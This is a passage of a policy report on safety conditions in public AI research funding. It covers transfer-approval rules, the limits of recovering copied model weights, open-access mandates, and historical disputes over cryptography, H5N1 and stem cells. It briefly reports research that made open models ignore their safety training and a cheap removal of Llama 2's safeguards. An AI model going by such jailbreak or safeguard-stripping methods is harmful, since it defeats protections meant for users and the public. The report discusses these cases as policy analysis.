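South Korea keeps a list of "national core technologies". A holder that developed one with state research money needs the government's approval before exporting it or accepting a foreign takeover, while a holder that used only its own money generally has to report the plan. In China, the body managing a state-funded project must approve any transfer or exclusive license of the project's intellectual property to a foreign party. Both rules exist mainly to protect national industry and security. An official who can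 refuse a transfer can usually ask for promises in return for approving it, but neither rule requires anyone to assess the technology's safety.

### Which designs could carry a safety duty

| Design | Main power | Use for a safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis manufacturing clause | Voids licences and takes title to inventions | Good, if the drafter adds a test and names weights |
| Genesis foreign-access term | Approves or refuses foreign access | Possible, through conditions on approval |
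| Israeli law | Approves, charges and prosecutes | Good for conditions; the payment adds nothing |
| CHIPS Act and small-business awards | Recover the award | Poor; they only put a price on the transfer |
| EU right to object | Refuses or sets conditions | Good, but only for ownership and exclusive licences |
| UK security law | Blocks a deal or sets conditions | Good for grave dangers only |
| South Korean and Chinese rules | Approve or refuse | Possible, but officials judge mainly by national interest |

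A power to approve transfers has an advantage over a term written years earlier, because the official can see what the model does and who wants it. The Department of Energy already negotiates this way over manufacturing. GAO describes a company that wanted to make a federally funded light-based technology in China. After negotiating with the department in 2020, the company agreed to use its American plants for six years and to avoid China and other countries of risk.

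Approval can also take years. One university told GAO that it had asked for a manufacturing waiver in 2015 and given up after more than six years of negotiation. A start-up might go bankrupt in that time. A deadline like the EU's 60 days would reduce the delay.

The approval also has to create a continuing duty to test the model. If the official checks it only once, before the transfer, nobody has to test the versions that the foreign firm makes later. One possible remedy is an undertaking like the Israeli one, in which the new owner makes a promise directly to the state. A funder could require this from every foreign buyer, with an arbitration clause and a deposit that the buyer loses if it skips a test.

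### Why none of them recovers copied weights

All these powers affect rights, money or people. The Department of Energy can void a licence, but the licensee's computers can still run the model. Taking title to a patent or requiring a refund doesn't disable the model either.

A model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes, so it fits on a phone and can be copied in minutes. A court can order the foreign firm to delete the weights, and the firm can certify that it has, but nobody can inspect every drive it might have used. The holder of a small protein-design model needs only one suitable computer to use it, whereas Rongke needed a factory, suppliers and skilled workers to use the battery recipe.

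Developers can hide a mark in a model's weights or behaviour that helps show where a copy came from. This could help the university prove its case in court, but not recover the file. The university would need to obtain the copy or be able to send it requests, and the mark would have to remain after any further training.

The university has more control if it keeps the model on its own server and sells the start-up access instead of handing over the weights. A foreign firm that bought the start-up would then acquire a service contract, and the university could suspend the service the same day if the buyer refused the safety terms. The buyer might still train an imitation on the answers it had collected, and the start-up would be worth less to investors without its own copy of the model. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for a model that had done badly on the toxin test.

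## What conditions do to open publication

If a university keeps a model on its own server, outsiders can't copy the weights, but they also can't study the model's internal workings. Any safety condition that limits release hinders research in a similar way, because scientists rely on checking and extending each other's results. The harm depends mainly on which results the condition withholds and for how long.

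### Paper, data, code and weights

The table shows what other researchers gain from each of a project's results, and how they might replace it if the team withheld it.

| Result | What others can do with it | How they could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Understand the method and judge the claims | Work out the idea independently |
| Data | Look for errors and train other models | Use public databases or repeat the experiments |
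| Code | Repeat the training and find mistakes | Write it again from the paper |
| Weights | Run, test and alter the model straight away | Train a similar model with the data and code |

If the protein-design grant closes only the weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power could train a near copy from the team's paper, data and code. The condition may still be worthwhile, since a lone poisoner is less likely than a large laboratory to manage a training run. To keep the model from a hostile government, the funder would also have to close some of the data or part of the method, which would hinder other scientists more.

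A team can also publish a model's weights but leave the most dangerous data out of its training. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model of DNA, with its weights, code and training data. The data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Later that year another team trained Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect humans and partly restored the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder, but doesn't stop someone who can get the data elsewhere.

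### Rules that require openness

Public funders usually push researchers towards openness. In August 2022 the White House science office told federal agencies to make the papers they fund free to read as soon as journals publish them, with policies in effect by the end of 2025. The NIH policy applies to papers that journals accepted from July 2025. Under the same White House guidance, agencies should also make the data behind these papers public by default, but they may allow for legal, privacy and security limits. These include limits in the funding agreement itself, so a safety condition in the agreement can exempt data from release.

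The policy has less need for a security exception covering papers because it doesn't require anyone to submit a paper to a journal, so a team can withhold a dangerous paper without breaking the rule. It is less clear whether the policy applies to model weights. The 2022 memorandum defines data as the factual records that others need to validate and replicate the findings. An official could argue that nobody can replicate a finding about a model without the model, while a university could reply that weights are not factual records. Naming weights in the agreement would avoid this dispute, as it would for the government's data rights.

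The Department of Energy puts scientific reports from Genesis Mission projects on a public website unless they contain patentable material or certain kinds of protected data. Recipients must keep classified information, export-controlled information and "other information not subject to release" out of the reports. The clause does not mention dangerous capabilities. A university could leave out a toxin recipe that was neither classified nor export-controlled only if another term in the agreement barred its release.

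Horizon Europe requires immediate open access to papers and asks researchers to keep data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Recipients may withhold data to protect legitimate interests or to meet their other obligations under the grant. The funder can also impose security requirements on sensitive results. Since 2022, UK Research and Innovation has required immediate open access to most of the papers it funds. Like the American policy, these rules let a funder restrict dangerous results, provided it puts the restriction in writing in advance.

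### The dispute over cryptography

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish important work on cryptography. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, had dominated the field. The National Science Foundation funded much of the academic work. In April 1977, NSA officials visited the foundation and claimed that the law gave their agency control over funding for cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no such law. The foundation kept making its own funding decisions but agreed to let the NSA review the technical quality of proposals.

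That July an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned an engineering society that cryptography papers at its conferences might break export law. Two Stanford students were due to present such work in October. Their professor, Martin Hellman, followed the advice of the university's lawyer and gave the talks himself. The government did not prosecute anyone.

In 1978 the US government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it soon after the university protested. Two years later the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, that it would not fund part of a proposed project because the National Security Agency wanted to pay for it. Adleman refused the agency's money, partly because he feared it might restrict the freedom to publish.

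The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education, with members from universities and the NSA, recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints were unnecessary and harmful to research.

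Voluntary review could not stop a paper from spreading once copies were circulating. In 1989 the NSA objected to an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from 1977, who by then worked at Xerox. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Open publication also exposed weak codes. Merkle and Hellman published an encryption method in 1978, and in 1982 Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, showed how to break it. Users could choose other methods, and some of those that survived public attack now protect online banking. The NSA's losses are harder to estimate because intelligence agencies do not disclose which messages they can no longer read.

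The dispute supports voluntary review for AI papers, but only where a small community knows and trusts the reviewers. Cryptographers also had a remedy that the developers of a toxin model may lack. Users of a broken code can switch to another, but people have no similar way to become resistant to a newly designed toxin.

### The dispute over H5N1

Two teams with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced one team's results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other team.

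In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions but cut the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The plan required a system for giving the full papers to vaccine researchers and health officials who needed them. None existed, and experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly. They favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

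The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. According to UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, officials saw an export licence as their only available instrument. In a letter to parliament that February, the government wrote that everyone should have access to the results and data of taxpayer-funded research, but that open communication could also spread knowledge to people who would misuse it.

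Fouchier applied for the licence under protest. Publishing without one could have led to up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. On 23 April 2012 the Dutch government held an international meeting of experts to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. It granted the licence four days later, as it told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

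Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge, on principle, the Dutch government's requirement that it get an export licence to publish its H5N1 findings. European export rules exempt basic scientific research, but a Dutch district court ruled in September 2013 that the government had been right to require a licence. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would need one too. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. According to The Trench, it held that the case had no merit because the centre had already applied for and received a licence.

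The researchers had therefore lost their chance of a ruling by obeying the government. A safety condition could avoid this by letting a researcher comply under protest and still appeal. It could also start the debate over publication earlier. Both governments began that debate after the teams had done the experiments, when suppressing the papers would have wasted much of the public's money and could not have erased what the scientists had already told their colleagues.

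### What secrecy and restricted tools cost

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 inventions secret, and lifted most of the orders together in November 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later research. It compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, and counted how often later patents cited each group.

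Across all firms, Gross found no clear effect on the chance of a later citation. But among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The difference came mostly from citations by inventions made three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but did not permanently prevent it.

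Firms with wartime contracts showed no such effect. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention, for example with a military supplier, and this may have helped them continue the work. But they also had the government as a customer, so the study does not establish that sharing explains the difference.

Firms that received many secrecy orders tended to move their patenting to other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Gross cannot be certain whether they invented less or only patented less. The policy does seem to have kept the inventions secret, since new technical terms from the secret patents became more common in books only after the orders ended.

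The wartime orders were much broader than a condition on model weights, because they could stop a firm from publishing or selling its invention at all. The study is still a useful warning about how long secrecy terms last. In AI, another team may reach the same result within months, and after that a secrecy term protects very little but still burdens the original researchers.

Murray and colleagues studied the opposite change, in which researchers gained access to a tool. The chemical company DuPont controlled two techniques for genetically engineering mice, called Cre-lox and OncoMouse. Academics needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. DuPont's agreements with NIH in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

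In a draft, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) tracked citations to 2,223 papers that each described new mice. They compared papers on mice that the agreements made more accessible with papers on mice that the agreements did not cover. After the agreements, annual citations to the first group were 21 per cent higher than the comparison predicted. Most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before, and many of them worked on new topics. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also report that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

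Model weights are research tools too, so closing them could keep newcomers and unusual ideas out of a field. But the mice did not become free for every purpose. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* notes that DuPont could still earn money from commercial applications. Research grew because the terms for academics became simple and cheap, and a funder could arrange similar terms for a restricted model. The study counts citations, so it does not measure the value of the extra research. Engineered mice also posed no comparable risk of misuse.

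### What security rules and funding limits cost

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on laboratories that work with listed pathogens, known as select agents. The laboratories had to register, secure the material and let the government vet their staff. Dias and colleagues examined research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. The number of papers rose, but so did funding, and each million dollars produced fewer papers. *Pathogen Security*, a later review of the rules, reports these averages:

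| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the rules did not cover | 26 | 17 |

Output per dollar also fell by about a third for the unregulated bacterium, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. *Pathogen Security* points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. A vaccine trial, for instance, may cost far more per paper than a laboratory experiment. A sudden increase in funding can also go into buildings and equipment before it produces any papers.

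The figures therefore don't show what safety rules cost, especially for AI, where a project needs secure servers rather than sealed laboratories. But they suggest that a funder should pay for compliance separately, because otherwise a university has to take the cost of testing and secure storage out of its research budget.

Limits on what public money can pay for have a different effect, because researchers can seek other funding. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracked how often researchers inside and outside the United States cited 16 founding papers in the field. For comparison, it used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered this method at about the same time, and the policy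 did not affect it.

American follow-on research was 35 to 40 per cent below the level the comparison predicted. The shortfall was about 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, then 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Researchers at the top 25 universities had almost caught up, but those at other American institutions had not. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the institute's work physically separate from its federally funded research. Other scientists found foreign partners. Papers co-written by American and foreign authors declined in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone declined more.

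Furman and colleagues cannot separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty surrounding it, and 16 papers are too few to support a firm conclusion. The policy also restricted research materials but left scientists free to publish. The study is still the most relevant of the four to the risk that researchers will turn down public money. Well-connected institutions avoided the condition, while others did less research. AI has far more private money than stem cell research had, so the teams most able to build a powerful model may also find it easiest to give up public funding.

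### The arguments over open AI research

The best argument for openness is that outsiders find faults developers miss. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used openly available language models to construct strings of text that made the models ignore their safety training. The strings also worked on commercial systems whose weights were secret. The method needed open weights because it relies on calculations inside the model. The work gave companies a reason to improve their defences before more people exploited the flaw.

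Openness also lets small companies and universities adopt safety methods they could not afford to develop. Publicly funded research is especially useful because companies seldom release their training code and sometimes hold back their papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. If universities restricted their research as well, independent scientists would have less to examine.

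The main argument against openness is that nobody can undo the release of weights. A developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers, but not the copies other people have downloaded. People may also remove the safeguards from those copies. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Delay can matter when the result is important enough. Mark and Scher describe how Leo Szilard and other physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940. One of those papers contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the physicists were a small group with a common enemy, and the basic science was already public. AI researchers are far more numerous, and many compete with one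 another.

The strength of the two arguments depends on the model. Public scrutiny is most useful for a general model that many people rely on and whose dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere. Relatively few people have the expertise to judge the protein-design model's toxin designs, and a selected group of them could probably find most of the serious faults. Releasing it publicly would therefore add less scrutiny and more danger than releasing a general model. Even then, the university should normally be free to publish that its safeguard failed, because other developers may be using the same one.

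### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages and look for harm before going further. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August two young computer scientists released a model about the size of the full GPT-2, having trained it with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. Staged release therefore gains only the time others need to catch up. That time can still be useful if someone spends it on testing or on building defences.

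A condition that only sets release dates gives the university no reason to use the time well. The protein grant could instead require a toxin test on a small version of the model before the team trains or shares a larger one. Abilities can appear or improve as models grow, so a good result for the small version would not prove the larger one safe, and the university would have to repeat the test at each stage.

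### Managed access

Under managed access, a team shares a result only with people it has approved. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, sending the weights to researchers who applied. Someone leaked the weights online within about a week. When many people hold copies, one careless recipient is enough to make the result public.

Managed access can also frustrate scientists without protecting much. In May 2024 Google DeepMind described in Nature AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to, but did not publish the code. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work. In November the company released the code and offered the weights to academics on request. The same month, a team at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model with similar accuracy.

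The Microsoft-led study of toxins that DNA screening programs missed is a more promising precedent. The team told the makers of the programs about the weakness and helped them fix it before publishing. It then gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who is asking for them and why, with stricter checks for the more dangerous tiers of material. The journal Science accepted this arrangement, which is much like the system that nobody could set up in time for the H5N1 papers.

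A funder could require something similar for the protein-design model. The agreement would have to state who decides on requests, what applicants must show, how quickly they receive an answer and how they can appeal. It would also have to provide money for handling requests after the grant ends. The Microsoft team gave the non-profit money to keep its service running, but a university with a three-year grant may have nobody left to answer requests in the fifth year.

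To reduce the risk of a leak, the university could keep the weights and let approved researchers run experiments on its server. This is more useful than an ordinary API because researchers could examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. They would still depend on the university's staff and computers. Without a deadline for deciding requests and an independent appeal against refusals, the university could deny access to critics or competitors and give safety as the reason.

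### Delayed publication

A short delay is the mildest of these terms if the agency has no veto. It helps only when someone can use the time, as the makers of the screening programs did. If no repair is possible, publishing the result will be just as dangerous after the delay, unless the agency uses the time to find another legal ground for restricting it.

Delay can also deprive researchers of credit, because a competitor may publish first. Students may need the paper to graduate or find a job. The agency could reduce these harms by letting the team publish a summary immediately and delaying only the dangerous details, which would also help preserve the export exemption for everything else. If officials missed the deadline, the team should be free to publish, so that an understaffed office could not suppress research by doing nothing.

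### Researchers who decline public money

Adleman refused NSA money and Stanford refused the artificial heart contract, both over control of publication. By contrast, researchers who had gone through Stanford's ethics review were willing to do so again. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that scientists object less to a review of their work's risks than to an official deciding whether they may publish.

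If a team declines an award because of a strict safety condition, a company may fund the project instead and neither test the model nor publish anything about it. The condition could therefore reduce both openness and safety, particularly if the team can easily raise private money. The funder can set stricter conditions when the team depends on a public supercomputer or on data that only the government holds.

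A funder could measure how much its condition hinders research and publication by recording how many applicants withdraw after seeing it, how long each review takes and how many papers change as a result. It could also introduce the condition in some programmes before others and compare them, as the economists did with patents and mice. Without such records, officials would probably hear about delayed papers from angry researchers but not about projects that researchers decided not to propose.
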